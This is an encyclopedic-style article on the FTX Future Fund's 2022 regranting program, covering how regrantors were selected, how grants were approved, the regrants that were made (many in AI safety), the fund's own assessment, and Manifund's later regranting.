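# The FTX Future Fund Regranting Program of 2022

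## How regrantors were chosen and how a grant was approved

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity, experimented with regranting. It assigned budgets to more than a hundred independent part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, and asked them to recommend grants and investments that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund kept the money until it had screened a recommendation, then made the payment, called a regrant, directly to the recipient.

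Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fortune (2022) reported that his estimated wealth had at one point passed $22 billion and that he had committed to give it all away over time. Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many people in the movement accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. On that view, a grant that slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence or an engineered pandemic may matter more than one that relieves suffering today.

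The fund opened on February 28, 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) listed a team of four: Nick Beckstead as chief executive, Leopold Aschenbrenner (who posted as "leopold"), the philosopher Will MacAskill, and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Beckstead had come from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, and described the new fund's outlook as very similar to Open Philanthropy's. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, all senior figures at FTX or its sister trading firm, had made major contributions to the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent. The team planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle distribute up to $1 billion.

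The fund's team of four had no specialist program officers and could not look closely at a large number of projects, so it set out to test ways of giving that would scale. In the first months it gave money in three ways. For the open call, the fund published a long list of project ideas, took applications from anyone for three weeks, and received more than 1,700. Staff-led grants went to projects the team had come across and liked. In regranting, the fund relied on outsiders to find projects, on the theory that large funders often do not know about the best opportunities. By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million.

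### Choosing the regrantors

According to Beckstead's *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (2022), the team designed the core of the program in early January and launched it in full in early April. Much of the work in between was talking to people the program might affect and changing the rules to lower the risks, including by adding a trial period with a small group. By the time of the public announcement, the fund had invited 21 people.

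To ask to join, others had to recommend at least one grant through the fund's form and fill out a short expression of interest (leopold and Beckstead 2022, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*). Anyone could also nominate someone else. The sample recommendation was a low-effort work test that gave the staff an example of the candidate's judgment and presumably also a lead on a project, whether or not the candidate got in.

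In its announcement, the fund asked for people with great grant ideas that it would probably miss. It thought good regrantors would know one of its areas of interest, judge people and projects well, have diverse networks, experiment, and be willing to get projects started instead of waiting for proposals. It also expected regrantors to act professionally, treat applicants decently, and consider how new money affects a small field.

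The Future Fund favored people who did not already have easy access to funds and who would learn from the job. The team warned in its announcement that many of the effective altruists it most admired would not get a budget. This makes sense for a funder looking for unfamiliar projects, since a well-connected person can usually bring an idea to a large donor anyway. But it conflicts somewhat with the wish for regrantors with wide networks, because people who know many promising founders and researchers tend to know the donors too.

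The program grew about fivefold in April. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported more than 100 regrantors and more than 50 "grant recommenders", a new, lesser role. Grant recommenders had no budget, but they could use a streamlined form and the staff gave them some deference.

The Future Fund partly randomized who took part in which version of the program. Beckstead gave two reasons for this: to make the process fairer and to lower its "expressive stakes", roughly, how much people could infer about someone's standing from an invitation. Staff, regrantors and applicants often moved in the same circles, and a lottery lets people who missed out attribute it to luck. Beckstead and colleagues later said the randomization had helped keep quarrels over selection rare. They did not explain who was in the draw or what the odds were.

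Parker Whitfill, commenting on the June update, suggested using the same feature for research. Economists often use the random assignment of court cases to judges to study how a judge's traits affect the outcome. Whitfill suggested that the fund could study its grantmakers in a similar way and learn, for example, whether those who prefer larger grants make better ones. Somebody would have to assess the projects a few years later, including those the fund had turned down.

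### From recommendation to payment

A regrantor started with a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, more often near the bottom of that range than the top. This budget was a limit up to which the fund would treat the regrantor's recommendations favorably, and the regrantor held no cash.

According to leopold and Beckstead, the fund would give regrantors some basic written guidance, and regrantors would come up with every grant idea themselves, handle all communication with the grantee and be responsible for the quality of their own work. They were not employees and could not speak for the fund.

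Regrantors could recommend grants to people they knew. They only had to disclose a conflict of interest, and the fund might then reject the grant if it felt uncomfortable. One commenter, who funded AI alignment work as an individual donor, worried that a strict conflict-of-interest rule would have blocked several of their most promising grants, which had come through personal connections. Aschenbrenner replied that a diverse network was part of what made a regrantor effective.

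Staff reviewed each recommendation with a presumption in favor of approving it. They looked for reasons to stop it, mainly possible harm from the project, conflicts of interest, and bad effects on the effective altruism community, rather than asking whether it was the best available use of the money.

In May 2022, Beckstead described how the fund approved a typical grant of any kind, partly to correct an impression that it did so on a whim. A staff member first screened the proposal for red flags. Where needed, colleagues then discussed it in dedicated chat channels, weighing the risks of legal trouble, bad publicity, interference with other grantmakers in the movement and harm to the community. Technical experts reviewed it if the subject required it. A second staff member had to endorse the grant, and there was another independent review before final signoff. For regrants, Beckstead added,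 the process focused on avoiding downsides, and any advice on improving the grant was optional.

The fund usually decided within 72 hours. Several people could review a proposal that quickly because they had only a narrow question to answer. After approval, the fund arranged the payment and planned to give no further help.

The June update describes one case from first contact to approval. Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, had written a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention. A regrantor came across the paper, found it promising and approached Leach about working on biosecurity policy full time. Leach also had an offer from a law firm, which needed an answer soon. The regrantor recommended a grant, the fund approved it within 24 hours, and Leach chose biosecurity. The grant was for $175,000 to support research and writing at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

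Leach had not been looking for a grant, so an application round would probably have missed him. Even the open call had a target of 14 days for decisions. But the fund picked this story to illustrate speed, and the fund itself claims that the regrantor "made the difference" between the two careers. A day also gave anyone other than the regrantor very little time to judge whether Leach was the right person or $175,000 the right amount, and the staff had chosen to trust the regrantor on both.

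### What the rules rewarded

The program's terms shifted between the launch and the summer.

| | leopold and Beckstead, February | Beckstead and colleagues, June |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot group | 21 people | 20 people |
| Budgets | $250,000 to a few million dollars | $100,000 to a few million dollars |
| Participants without a budget | Not mentioned | More than 50 in one passage, more than 60 in another |
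| Main points of screening | Downside risk, conflicts of interest, fit with the fund's charitable mission and tax-exempt status | Downsides, conflicts of interest, community effects |
| Pay | By quality and volume of grantmaking | The same, with a part that depended on the fund's own later grants |
| Extra budget | Not mentioned | Available to regrantors whose work the fund wanted to see more of |
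| End of the trial | After about six months | End of September in one passage, October in others |

Some of these differences are errors in counting or wording, but the lower minimum budget is probably a real change. It fits the move from about 20 people to more than 100, because a small first budget limits the fund's losses if it has misjudged someone, and the fund can always add more.

Paying regrantors by the volume of their grants gave them a reason to look for projects. On its own, it would also have rewarded spending for its own sake, so pay was supposed to depend on quality too. Neither the announcement nor the update gives a rate of pay or explains how the fund measured quality. The fund was also reluctant to approve grants to organizations that effective altruist donors already supported. This made it harder for regrantors to use up their budgets in the easiest way, by giving to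 a few familiar organizations.

Regrantors earned the later part of their pay when they gave a new project its first money and the Future Fund afterwards funded the project directly. This encouraged early bets on projects that could grow, as the fund wanted, and gave regrantors some reason to care how the projects turned out. It also rewarded regrantors for guessing what the staff would like. A regrantor who backed an excellent project that the staff never came to like would get nothing from this part of the scheme, even though the program existed to find what the staff would overlook.

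Unspent budgets expired, so regrantors had little reason to save money for a better idea the next year. Top-ups also encouraged spending, since they went to people who had used up their first budget and made grants that the fund liked. Despite these incentives, over half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, more than two months after the full launch, while a few extremely active ones had spent everything and received more.

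Manifund, which began a smaller regranting scheme in July 2023 and credited the Future Fund with pioneering the model, started with unpaid volunteers. Its co-founder Austin Chen suspected that the Future Fund's pay for regrantors had created bad incentives and looked bad, and he found it hard to decide whether to pay by the grant, by the hour, or by commission. Ozzie Gooen, who had served on another grantmaking committee, the Long-Term Future Fund, replied that the work was tough and that some people could do it only if they were paid. Chen gave no examples, so the point remains open, but his worry is reasonable when part of someone's income depends on how much of another person's money they grant.

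### The private list

The fund did not publish its regrantors' names. When asked in March 2022 whether the fund would identify the first cohort, Aschenbrenner said it had no plans to do so for now and gave no reason. Other people offered reasons, mostly in the comments under the June update, after one reader asked for a list of regrantors' email addresses sorted by subject.

Jeff Kaufman guessed that requests would overwhelm anyone on a list of regrantors. He understood regranting as a way to use what people already knew about those around them, not as the appointment of a hundred new officials to take applications. The reader who had asked for the list thought that well-written cold emails need not annoy anyone.

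Ryan Carey raised a more serious objection, that a public list would make the system easy to game and leave it exposed to single regrantors who funded harmful projects on their own. Somebody with a bad proposal could take it to one regrantor after another until one misjudged it, and a longer list would make this more likely. The objection is weaker because regrantors did not hold the money and the staff screened every recommendation for this kind of harm.

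Another commenter, Gavin, worried about the regrantors themselves. An applicant could read everything a regrantor had written and tailor a proposal to match. Any new acquaintance might be after money, which is hard in a community where colleagues are often friends. A former grantmaker had told Gavin that flattery was part of the reason for leaving the job, and Gavin would probably have refused to do the job publicly. Linch, another participant, doubted that this was clearly worse than how people already treat anyone with prestige or jobs to offer. Gavin thought it was, because grantmakers have an explicit duty to listen to applicants.

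Gavin also listed the risks of keeping the list private: nepotism, too little accountability, and an incentive to spend time socializing in the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives. Gavin considered these risks smaller but noted that the open call had until then balanced the private list by giving strangers a way to seek funding. This weakens the case for secrecy, because the open call had closed on March 21, and in June the fund had no plans for another in the next couple of months. It had also withdrawn its public form for recommending grants. Someone whom no regrantor knew then had no obvious way to get funding. As late as October 2022, a reader asked under the original announcement whether people seeking funds could approach regrantors, and suspected they could not because there was no public list. Gavin had proposed a compromise in which a regrantor would post anonymously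 about what they wanted to fund and attach a form.

In May, Peter Wildeford commented on Beckstead's post that the fund's grants were hard to criticize because it had not disclosed many of them, and Bankman-Fried agreed. The fund published a page of regrants with its June update. Outsiders could then debate particular grants, but the page did not show who had recommended them or how that person knew the recipient.

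Manifund took the opposite approach to the Future Fund and published the regrantor, recipient, amount and reasons for each grant. In its launch thread, an anonymous commenter objected that the founder's wife had a $50,000 budget and little experience. Chen acknowledged the potential conflict and publicly defended the choice. Other readers joined the discussion, and some thought the criticism was needlessly harsh on one person. Under the Future Fund's approach, only insiders could have raised such an objection. Publishing these details did less to help outsiders get grants. Manifund's team conceded that its first regrantors came overwhelmingly from the United States and the Bay Area, and that people without connections there found it much harder to get funded.

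## What the regrantors funded

The Future Fund set aside more than $100 million for regrantors to use between April and October 2022. By mid-June they had made 168 regrants totaling about $31 million, according to Beckstead and colleagues, an average of about $185,000 each. Grants made in the fund's other two ways were larger on average. The open call had given about $26 million to 69 projects, an average of roughly $380,000, and 25 staff-led grants had totaled about $73 million, an average of $2.9 million.

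More than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant, so a minority made all 168. If there were not many more than 100 regrantors, about 50 people made these grants, an average of three to four each.

The fund later gave a higher figure, reported in a short item on the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). By September 1, regrantors had committed more than $50 million and staff more than $160 million. ChainCatcher's $210 million total counts the two separately, but Fortune reported only the $160 million, as the amount the fund had awarded by that date, so it is unclear whether that amount included regrants. By ChainCatcher's figures, regrantors slowed down over the summer, from roughly $3 million a week between the full launch in early April and mid-June to somewhat under $2 million a week after that. They had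 committed around half of their allotment with a month of the trial left. The amount actually paid may have been lower, since the fund paid some grants in installments.

### Many small grants and a few large ones

The breakdown by size exists only for the June total.

| | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to $500,000 | $500,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrants | 110 (about $2 million) | 47 ($7 million) | 11 ($23 million) |
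| Open call | 6 (under $1 million) | 49 ($12 million) | 14 ($15 million) |
| Staff-led grants | 3 (under $1 million) | 6 ($2 million) | 16 ($71 million) |

Eleven regrants accounted for roughly three-quarters of the money. The 110 smallest were about two-thirds of the grants but only some 6 percent of the money, averaging around $20,000 each.

Of the Future Fund's 119 small grants, 110 came from regrantors. The fund's staff of four could hardly spend hours investigating a student who needed $5,000 for the summer, but a regrantor who already knew the student could write up the case quickly. More than 20 regrants of $3,000 to $20,000 went to university students for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. Beckstead and colleagues also counted more than 30 grants for training or changing careers, ranging from $1,450 to $175,000, with the largest funding Braden Leach's move into biosecurity.

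The fund named five of the 11 large regrants in its June update: Ought ($5 million), the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting ($2 million), the Federation of American Scientists ($1 million), Manifold Markets ($1 million) and the Public Editor project ($500,000). These five received $9.5 million, about 30 percent of the money regrantors had given.

### Artificial intelligence

AI was the largest field in regranting by both number and money, as the fund's June figures show.

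| Field | Regrants | Money from regrants | All Future Fund grants | All Future Fund money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 60 | $11 million | 76 | $20 million |
| Effective altruism | 41 | $7 million | 61 | $34 million |
| Economic growth | 5 | $5 million | 9 | $7 million |
| Epistemic institutions | 12 | $4 million | 21 | $8 million |
| Empowering exceptional people | 10 | $3 million | 18 | $10 million |
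| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 11 | $1 million | 30 | $30 million |
| Values and reflective processes | 7 | $1 million | 13 | $3 million |
| Space governance | 5 | Under $1 million | 7 | Under $1 million |
| Great power relations | 3 | Under $1 million | 6 | $2 million |
| Research that can help us improve | 2 | Under $1 million | 4 | $1 million |
| Other | 12 | Under $1 million | 17 | $16 million |
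| Total | 168 | $31 million | 262 | $132 million |

Regrantors made nearly four in five of the Future Fund's AI grants and supplied over half of its AI money. About 35 percent of regranted money went to AI, compared with about a tenth of the fund's other money. But regrantors supplied only about $1 million of the $30 million that went to biosecurity. One likely reason is that biosecurity projects were often expensive. Staff put $10 million into one company, HelixNano, for early trials of a Covid-19 vaccine meant to work against all variants. Regrantors had budgets of a few million dollars at most, so none could have provided that much. Much AI safety work needed only a salary and some computing time, and many of the people who wanted to do it were already in the regrantors' circles.

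The AI total depends heavily on one decision, the $5 million for Ought. Without it, regrantors would have supplied about $6 million of the remaining $15 million, less than half, though their lead in the number of AI grants would hardly have changed.

Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. The fund supported Ought for its relevance to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Ought wanted to build "process-based" systems, in which people supervise the steps a system takes to reach an answer instead of judging only the final result. This might let people keep control of work whose results they could not easily check.

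Regrantors also paid for training. The ML Safety Scholars Program received up to $490,000 to teach as many as 100 students machine learning and AI safety over nine weeks in the summer. A six-week AI safety residency in Berkeley received $60,000.

Five contests in AI received about $525,000 altogether:

- The Inverse Scaling prize ($250,000) was for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Models usually improve as they grow, so such a task may reveal a flaw that more computing power would not fix.
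- MineRL BASALT ($155,000) tested ways of using human feedback to train AI in the video game Minecraft, where the desired behavior is not a piece of text.
- The Trojan Detection Challenge ($50,000) asked entrants to find out whether a neural network would suddenly change its behavior under some unknown condition.
- Two competitions for better public materials on existential risk from AI shared $40,000.
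- Prizes at a computer vision conference ($30,000) went to three papers on making AI systems robust to adversarial inputs, chosen partly for their relevance to longer-term threats.

A funder that does not know whom to fund can use a contest to pay for good work by strangers, but the regrantor still had to know someone who could run the contest.

Other regrants went to forecasting AI and its dangers. AI Impacts received up to $250,000 to repeat a widely cited 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. A project called Modeling Transformative AI Risks received $272,000 for two researchers, one or two assistants and a consulting firm to build a quantitative model of how these risks arise and what might reduce them. Olle Häggström, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, received $380,000 for research on existential risk and AI, along with supervision,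 outreach and policy work.

Two smaller grants show that regrantors were willing to back ideas at an early stage. Apart Research received $95,000 to start an organization that would share AI safety research ideas, publish teaching materials and bring new people into the field. ALTER, a research and advocacy group, received $200,000 to employ a mathematician for one and a half to three years to work with Vanessa Kosoy, who is trying to ground AI safety in mathematical learning theory.

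Regrantors also funded individuals. Andi Peng received $42,600 for four months of salary and computing for alignment research, and Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of AI safety research. Another researcher received $50,000 for six months of independent research. That is about $8,300 a month, compared with $12,500 for Kwa, and the fund did not explain the difference in its short grant descriptions. Other grants paid for an undergraduate's work on the safety of language models ($46,000), a summer of alignment research in Berkeley ($28,500) and a study of how cryptography might help AI safety ($28,000).

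The open call funded a somewhat different group. Its 15 AI grants averaged over $300,000 and included $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators.

### Forecasting, policy and the movement itself

Outside AI, some of the largest regrants went to forecasting, which the fund classed under epistemic institutions, meaning ways of helping society form accurate beliefs. A $2 million regrant to the Swift Centre paid for a director and a team of expert forecasters to predict trends in charts from the website Our World in Data, among other things, and to explain their reasons. Through its open call, the fund had separately given the Good Judgment Project $300,000 to forecast ten of the site's charts. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because the Swift Centre's regrant also paid to create a new organization,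 but the fund supported nearly the same idea through both streams.

Manifold Markets was building a prediction market, where users bet play money on future events and the price served as an estimate of how likely each event was. The company was also experimenting with markets in which forecasters could direct charitable donations. The $1 million was an investment. Smaller regrants included $200,000 for Squiggle, a programming language for estimates that include uncertainty, and $190,000 for Confido, an app for making forecasts within a group. Another $215,000 went to Impact Markets, a project to let investors fund charitable work early and earn a return if others later judged it successful.

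In policy, the Federation of American Scientists received $1 million to employ a researcher and an assistant for three years to work on AI policy and high-skill immigration. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, received $75,000 for events and podcast episodes linking immigration reform to national security. Another $137,500 went to an essay contest about a document that guides how the US government weighs costs and benefits. The organizers hoped that a revision would take existential risks into account.

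ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team, received $150,000 to set up an organization that could respond rapidly to events like Covid-19. Moncef Slaoui, who had directed Operation Warp Speed, the US government's Covid-19 vaccine program, received the same amount to write a memoir. A student received $32,000 for a master's degree in architecture, with the aim of building shelters where people could survive a catastrophe.

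Effective altruism was the second-largest field, with 41 regrants and $7 million. Some of the money went to infrastructure, such as $52,000 to rent and furnish an office in Zurich for a year, $120,000 for advice on running organizations, and $100,000 to plan legal services for the movement. Some went to publicity, including $250,000 for School of Thinking, a media project that would make videos and social media posts about longtermism and effective altruism. Regrantors also paid for criticism of the movement, giving $100,000 in prizes for an essay contest criticizing effective altruism's ideas or work and $46,000 for one person to spend six months researching such criticisms.

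A few grants were only loosely connected to any of this. The Public Editor project received $500,000 to label misinformation and errors of reasoning in popular news articles, using both people and machine learning. Joshua Greene, a Harvard professor, received $250,000 to test and release an online quiz meant to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. Dwarkesh Patel, whom the fund called a promising podcaster, received $76,000 for staff, equipment and travel.

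### Gaps in the public record

These examples come from a partial list. By late July 2022 the fund's public pages listed 112 grants and investments. Of these, 46 were regrants, worth about $14.5 million, and the other 66 came from the open call and from staff. Regrantors had made 110 grants of under $50,000 by mid-June, but the July list included only 13 that small. It included the same five large regrants as the June update, so the recipients of six others, worth about $13.5 million, were still not public. Regrantors had put $5 million into economic growth, but the listed regrants that might belong to that field total little more than $1 million, even counting all of the Federation of American Scientists' grant. The list also omitted the $200,000 for Squiggle, which the fund had announced a few weeks earlier.

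The fund updated its pages in September. ChainCatcher reported a total of more than $50 million in regrants for September 1, but in November a reader put the total on the regrants page at $32 million. Another reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which was not a regrant, had been on the site on August 31 but later disappeared.

On December 16, after FTX's collapse, vipulnaik (2022) reported in *FTX Future Fund's website is down, ftx.tghp.co.uk still seems to work* that every page of the official site returned an error. A copy remained on the server of the company that seemed to have designed the site, but a commenter pointed out that it dated from June and showed a lower total than the final version. The Internet Archive had kept later snapshots, including one of the regrants page from October 24.

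Smith (2022), in *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*, linked to those snapshots and wondered why the lists were so short. Marcus Abramovitch replied that they were very probably complete and calculated a total of $132,745,920. The lists seem unlikely to be complete, because that total is about $77 million below what the fund had reportedly committed by September, and the July list left out most of the small regrants.

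Readers of the surviving copies also need to distinguish regrants from other funding, because some recipients received both. Manifold Markets received a $500,000 grant for a charity prediction market in addition to its $1 million regrant, and ALTER received $320,000 from outside the regranting program in addition to its $200,000 regrant. Most regrants can be identified by their descriptions, nearly all of which begin "This regrant". The lists include only approved grants, so they don't show which of the regrantors' proposals the fund turned down.

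## How well the model worked

The Future Fund published one assessment of regranting, in June 2022, when the full program was about two and a half months old. Beckstead and colleagues called regranting the funding model they were "currently most excited about" and guessed that it should continue in some form. They graded it on seven outcomes relative to their expectations.

| Outcome | Grade in June 2022 |
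|---|---|
| Finding promising things to fund that staff did not know about | Better than expected |
| Launching new projects | Promising signs, too early to tell |
| Bringing in new people | Promising signs, too early to tell |
| Avoiding wasteful spending | Better than expected, but too early to tell |
| Avoiding ill-advised or harmful grants | Better than expected |
| Avoiding quarrels over who got a budget and how much | Better than expected |
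| Doing all this without a lot of staff time | About as expected |

The first grade rested on the staff's sense that they would not otherwise have known about most of the regrants, and that these were about as good as the fund's other grants. On new projects, they could only point to founders who had done impressive work before, mostly in areas less related to the fund's aims. The evidence on new people came largely from small grants for study and career changes, and it takes years to find out whether funding a student's summer of AI safety research was useful.

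The staff said that few proposals had looked harmful or inappropriate, and that screening had stopped some of those. They conceded that their caution might also have made them miss some worthwhile grants. They gave no count of rejections, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the screening made.

These grades are relative to expectations that the fund had never published in detail. In February, Leopold and Beckstead had said they wanted to "decisively test" the model. Success would mean great grants that the fund would have missed, new people launching projects, and the discovery of people who could become strong grantmakers. They set no thresholds for these outcomes, and the June list has no grade for finding strong grantmakers. The closest thing to one is a handful of anonymous quotations, chosen by the fund, from regrantors who had found the role motivating. One said that a first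 grant had led someone from the startup world to found a nonprofit.

### The open call and the staff's own grants

The open call did worse by the fund's own account. The fund supported 69 of more than 1,700 applications, or 4 percent. First reviewers gave about a fifth of the applications, some 340, at least six out of ten, which meant that they deserved fairly close consideration. The fund supported 18 percent of those and turned down the other 280 or so. The staff found the process distracting and spent much of their time debating borderline cases.

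Beckstead and colleagues had hoped the open call would attract founders from neighboring circles, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk. It mostly attracted people who already worked in the fund's areas or belonged to the effective altruism community. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while the fund wanted projects that could start small and grow. The open call did better in biosecurity, where it turned up work on protective equipment and pathogen sterilization that the staff might not otherwise have considered. The fund put $12 million into biosecurity through the open call, about twelve times as much as through regrantors.

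The commenter Locke_USA doubted that the fund should conclude much about outside founders from this round. Three weeks is a short time for someone with a full-time job and no ties to effective altruism to work out a fundable idea. Another commenter, Minh Nguyen, followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter but heard of the fund only in mid-April, after the deadline. Regrantors had months, and their job was to look for projects to fund.

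The staff-led grants turned out about as the staff had expected. They were a good use of time, but the best projects would largely have found money elsewhere, and the staff did not expect the method to scale very far. This favors regranting if regrantors found projects that nobody else would have funded. But the fund compared regrants only with what its own staff knew about, and a project unknown to four people at the Future Fund might still have got money from another donor.

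The staff spent less than half as much time per dollar on regranting as on the open call. Since the two programs had given away similar sums, regranting must have taken less than about 60 percent of the hours that the open call took. Some of the regranting hours went into designing the program, so the staff expected regranting to compare even better in the future.

The Future Fund also claimed that its other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour as the open call. Dominik Peters asked whether this counted regrantors' time. Nobody from the fund replied in the thread, but Owen Cotton-Barratt said that a fair comparison would be hard either way. The open call presumably took much more of applicants' time, and an hour of an applicant's time shouldn't count the same as an hour of a grantmaker's.

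*Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), from the later program Manifund, recommends that regrantors work at least five hours a month. If the 50 or so active regrantors of 2022 each worked that much, they put in about 250 hours a month, the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees, which is a lot next to a staff of four. But if each applicant to the open call spent just five hours on the form, applicants spent 8,500 hours in total, over four years of full-time work, nearly all of it on applications that failed. Outside advisers also spent time on the open call. On these assumptions, counting everyone's time would make regranting look better relative to the open call, though the answer depends on how much an applicant's hour is worth.

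Time per dollar is a poor measure of success because a funder can always improve it by making bigger grants. One staff-led grant, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy for its own grantmaking, was about half as large as all 168 regrants combined.

### Finding a project and deciding to fund it

The fund said that its staff would not otherwise have known about most of the regrants. It also said that, for about 80 percent of the money, staff would probably have been happy to make the grant even without deferring much to the regrantor. At face value, these claims suggest that regrantors were useful mainly for finding projects, and that staff would usually have made the same decision once they knew about a project.

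The other 20 percent of the $31 million, about $6 million, depended on deference, because staff might have refused those grants, or at least hesitated, if they had judged the projects by their ordinary standards.

Beckstead and colleagues offered the 80 percent figure as a sign that regrantors were not wasting money. It is reassuring for anyone who trusts the staff's judgment, but it gives less support to the case for giving regrantors budgets. The fund said it liked regranting partly because it covered the staff's blind spots. A grant that the staff would have approved anyway can make up for their not knowing about a project, but it can't correct their judgment. If the figure had been 100 percent, the fund could have considered paying the same people to recommend projects to the staff instead.

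The two claims are hard to combine because the 80 percent is a share of the money, while "a majority of our regrants" sounds like a count. Eleven grants made up $23 million of the total, or about 74 percent. If staff would have approved all 11, deference could have decided most of the 157 smaller grants. Alternatively, the $5 million for Ought could account for most of the $6 million that depended on deference. Similarly, 85 of the smallest regrants would be a majority but would have cost less than $2 million, so regrantors may have found many small projects while most of the money went to organizations that staff already knew. At least one large recipient, Manifold Markets, had also applied to the open call, so staff would have come across it without a regrantor.

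Delegation can also help when it doesn't change the funding decision. The fund's staff could not have examined 168 proposals in depth at the same speed, as their experience with the open call shows. Having a budget may also lead people to look harder for grants. The fund's public form for recommending grants produced less useful information than the fund had hoped. This is only weak evidence that budgets help, because anyone could use the form, whereas the fund selected and paid its regrantors.

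The grant recommenders, who had no budgets, would have been a better comparison group, especially because the fund assigned the roles partly by lottery. If they found projects as good as those the regrantors found, the budgets added little. The fund never published separate results for the recommenders.

### Proposals for a better test, and the missing review

The June assessment cannot show what the grants achieved, because the staff were evaluating their own program, most funded projects had barely begun, and nobody had tracked comparable projects that were not funded.

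Parker Whitfill's comment under the update, which drew the comparison with randomly assigned judges, proposed two other ways to measure the effects. The first was a regression discontinuity design. If a funder decides marginal cases by votes or scores, projects just above the cutoff should closely resemble those just below it, so a later difference in their results would be an estimate of the funding's effect. The open call's first-round scores would not have worked for this, because the fund rejected more than four-fifths of the applications that scored six or higher. The fund would have needed final scores and a fixed cutoff. The second was to partly randomize approvals, which gives the most reliable estimate but requires the funder to turn down some projects that it would like to support.

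The analogy with judges is imperfect because regrantors found their own projects, whereas courts assign cases at random. A regrantor who prefers large grants may also know more experienced people, so if those grants did well, it would be hard to tell whether the size of the grants or the experience of the recipients was responsible. The lottery for places could have answered the narrower question of how projects in the circles of people who drew a budget fared compared with those in the circles of people who drew the lesser role or nothing. Even then, with so few regrantors and so much of the money in 11 grants, one extreme success or failure could have dominated the results.

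Nobody on the fund's staff responded to Whitfill's suggestions in the thread. The staff planned a more systematic review of the process and the quality of the grants in October, and they were working on a standard way to estimate cost-effectiveness. They appear never to have published either, and the September totals that ChainCatcher reported don't measure the grants' quality. On October 18, a reader, Carson Jones, asked under the original announcement whether the program was finished and got no reply. The staff quit the following month, as Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022).

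Later accounts still rely on the June assessment. Manifund, for example, cited it as evidence of regranting's promise when launching its own program in 2023. Manifund also wrote that the Future Fund had distributed about $100 million over the program's six months. If that figure refers to regrants, it is about double the last reported commitments and matches the amount the fund had set aside.

### Manifund's later experience

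Manifund has run regranting for AI safety every year since 2023 and publishes its grants, so it provides some of the follow-up that the 2022 program lacks. However, Manifund has a stake in the model's reputation. Its co-founder Austin Chen also co-founded Manifold Markets, and Manifund grew out of the charity that Manifold set up to receive its Future Fund grant.

Fourteen regrantors took part in Manifund's first round, with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. One anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million of the roughly $2 million total. Other donors could add to the budget of any regrantor they trusted, and people seeking money could post projects on the site. Like the Future Fund, Manifund kept the right to veto grants but promised to defer strongly to regrantors. Chen noted within weeks that regrantors were spending more slowly than expected, a problem the Future Fund had also had.

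Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), a review for Manifund, identified three regrants that had gone well and three that did not suit the program. Richardson's favorite was Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Four regrantors gave it $143,200 in 2023, its first research funding. The largest contributor, Evan Hubinger, had mentored the founder and so knew things about the project that a distant donor could not. Richardson also praised a $37,000 regrant to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology that had been running on $35,000 a year. The third was $9,000 for an overview of AI safety research, which later attracted $17,000 from other donors.

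The poor fits were all larger:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the Future Fund, gave $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a new test of AI abilities. The proposal was confidential, Epoch already had major funders, and Richardson worried that such tests speed up AI development.
- Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to one of the center's own projects. Richardson thought the money well spent but saw little use for a regranting program if donors could simply give to the center. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example, because the project had only just launched.
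- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy organization that Richardson feared was growing too fast. Gleave defended the grant, partly because SaferAI could not take money from Open Philanthropy.

The pattern Chen saw in these cases was a large grant to an established organization by a single, very busy regrantor. He did not think such grants were necessarily bad, but he thought other funders could make them just as well. The 80 percent figure raises the same doubt about the Future Fund. By Chen's standard, its 110 small regrants look well suited to the model, but some of the biggest, such as $1 million for the long-established Federation of American Scientists, look less suited to it.

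Knowing a lot of people may also matter less than the Future Fund assumed. One of Manifund's first regrantors expected their unusually large professional network to be their main advantage, but only one of their eight grants came from asking that network for recommendations, and only one from something they would have known privately anyway. The regrantor guessed that the network helped so little because too few conversations took place in person, because people don't naturally watch for opportunities on someone else's behalf, and because a share of a $50,000 budget was too small for the best kind of tip, which is that a certain person should start a certain organization. The budget problem would have affected Future Fund regrantors less, since they had at least $100,000 and often more.

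Several early Manifund grantees have done well since. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a $7,200 regrant that paid for five weeks of Robert Long's research on AI consciousness. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and has evaluated the welfare of a frontier AI model at its developer's request. Manifund compiled its list of successes partly by asking an AI model to rank its past grants, and it argues that a few big hits are enough to prove the program's value.

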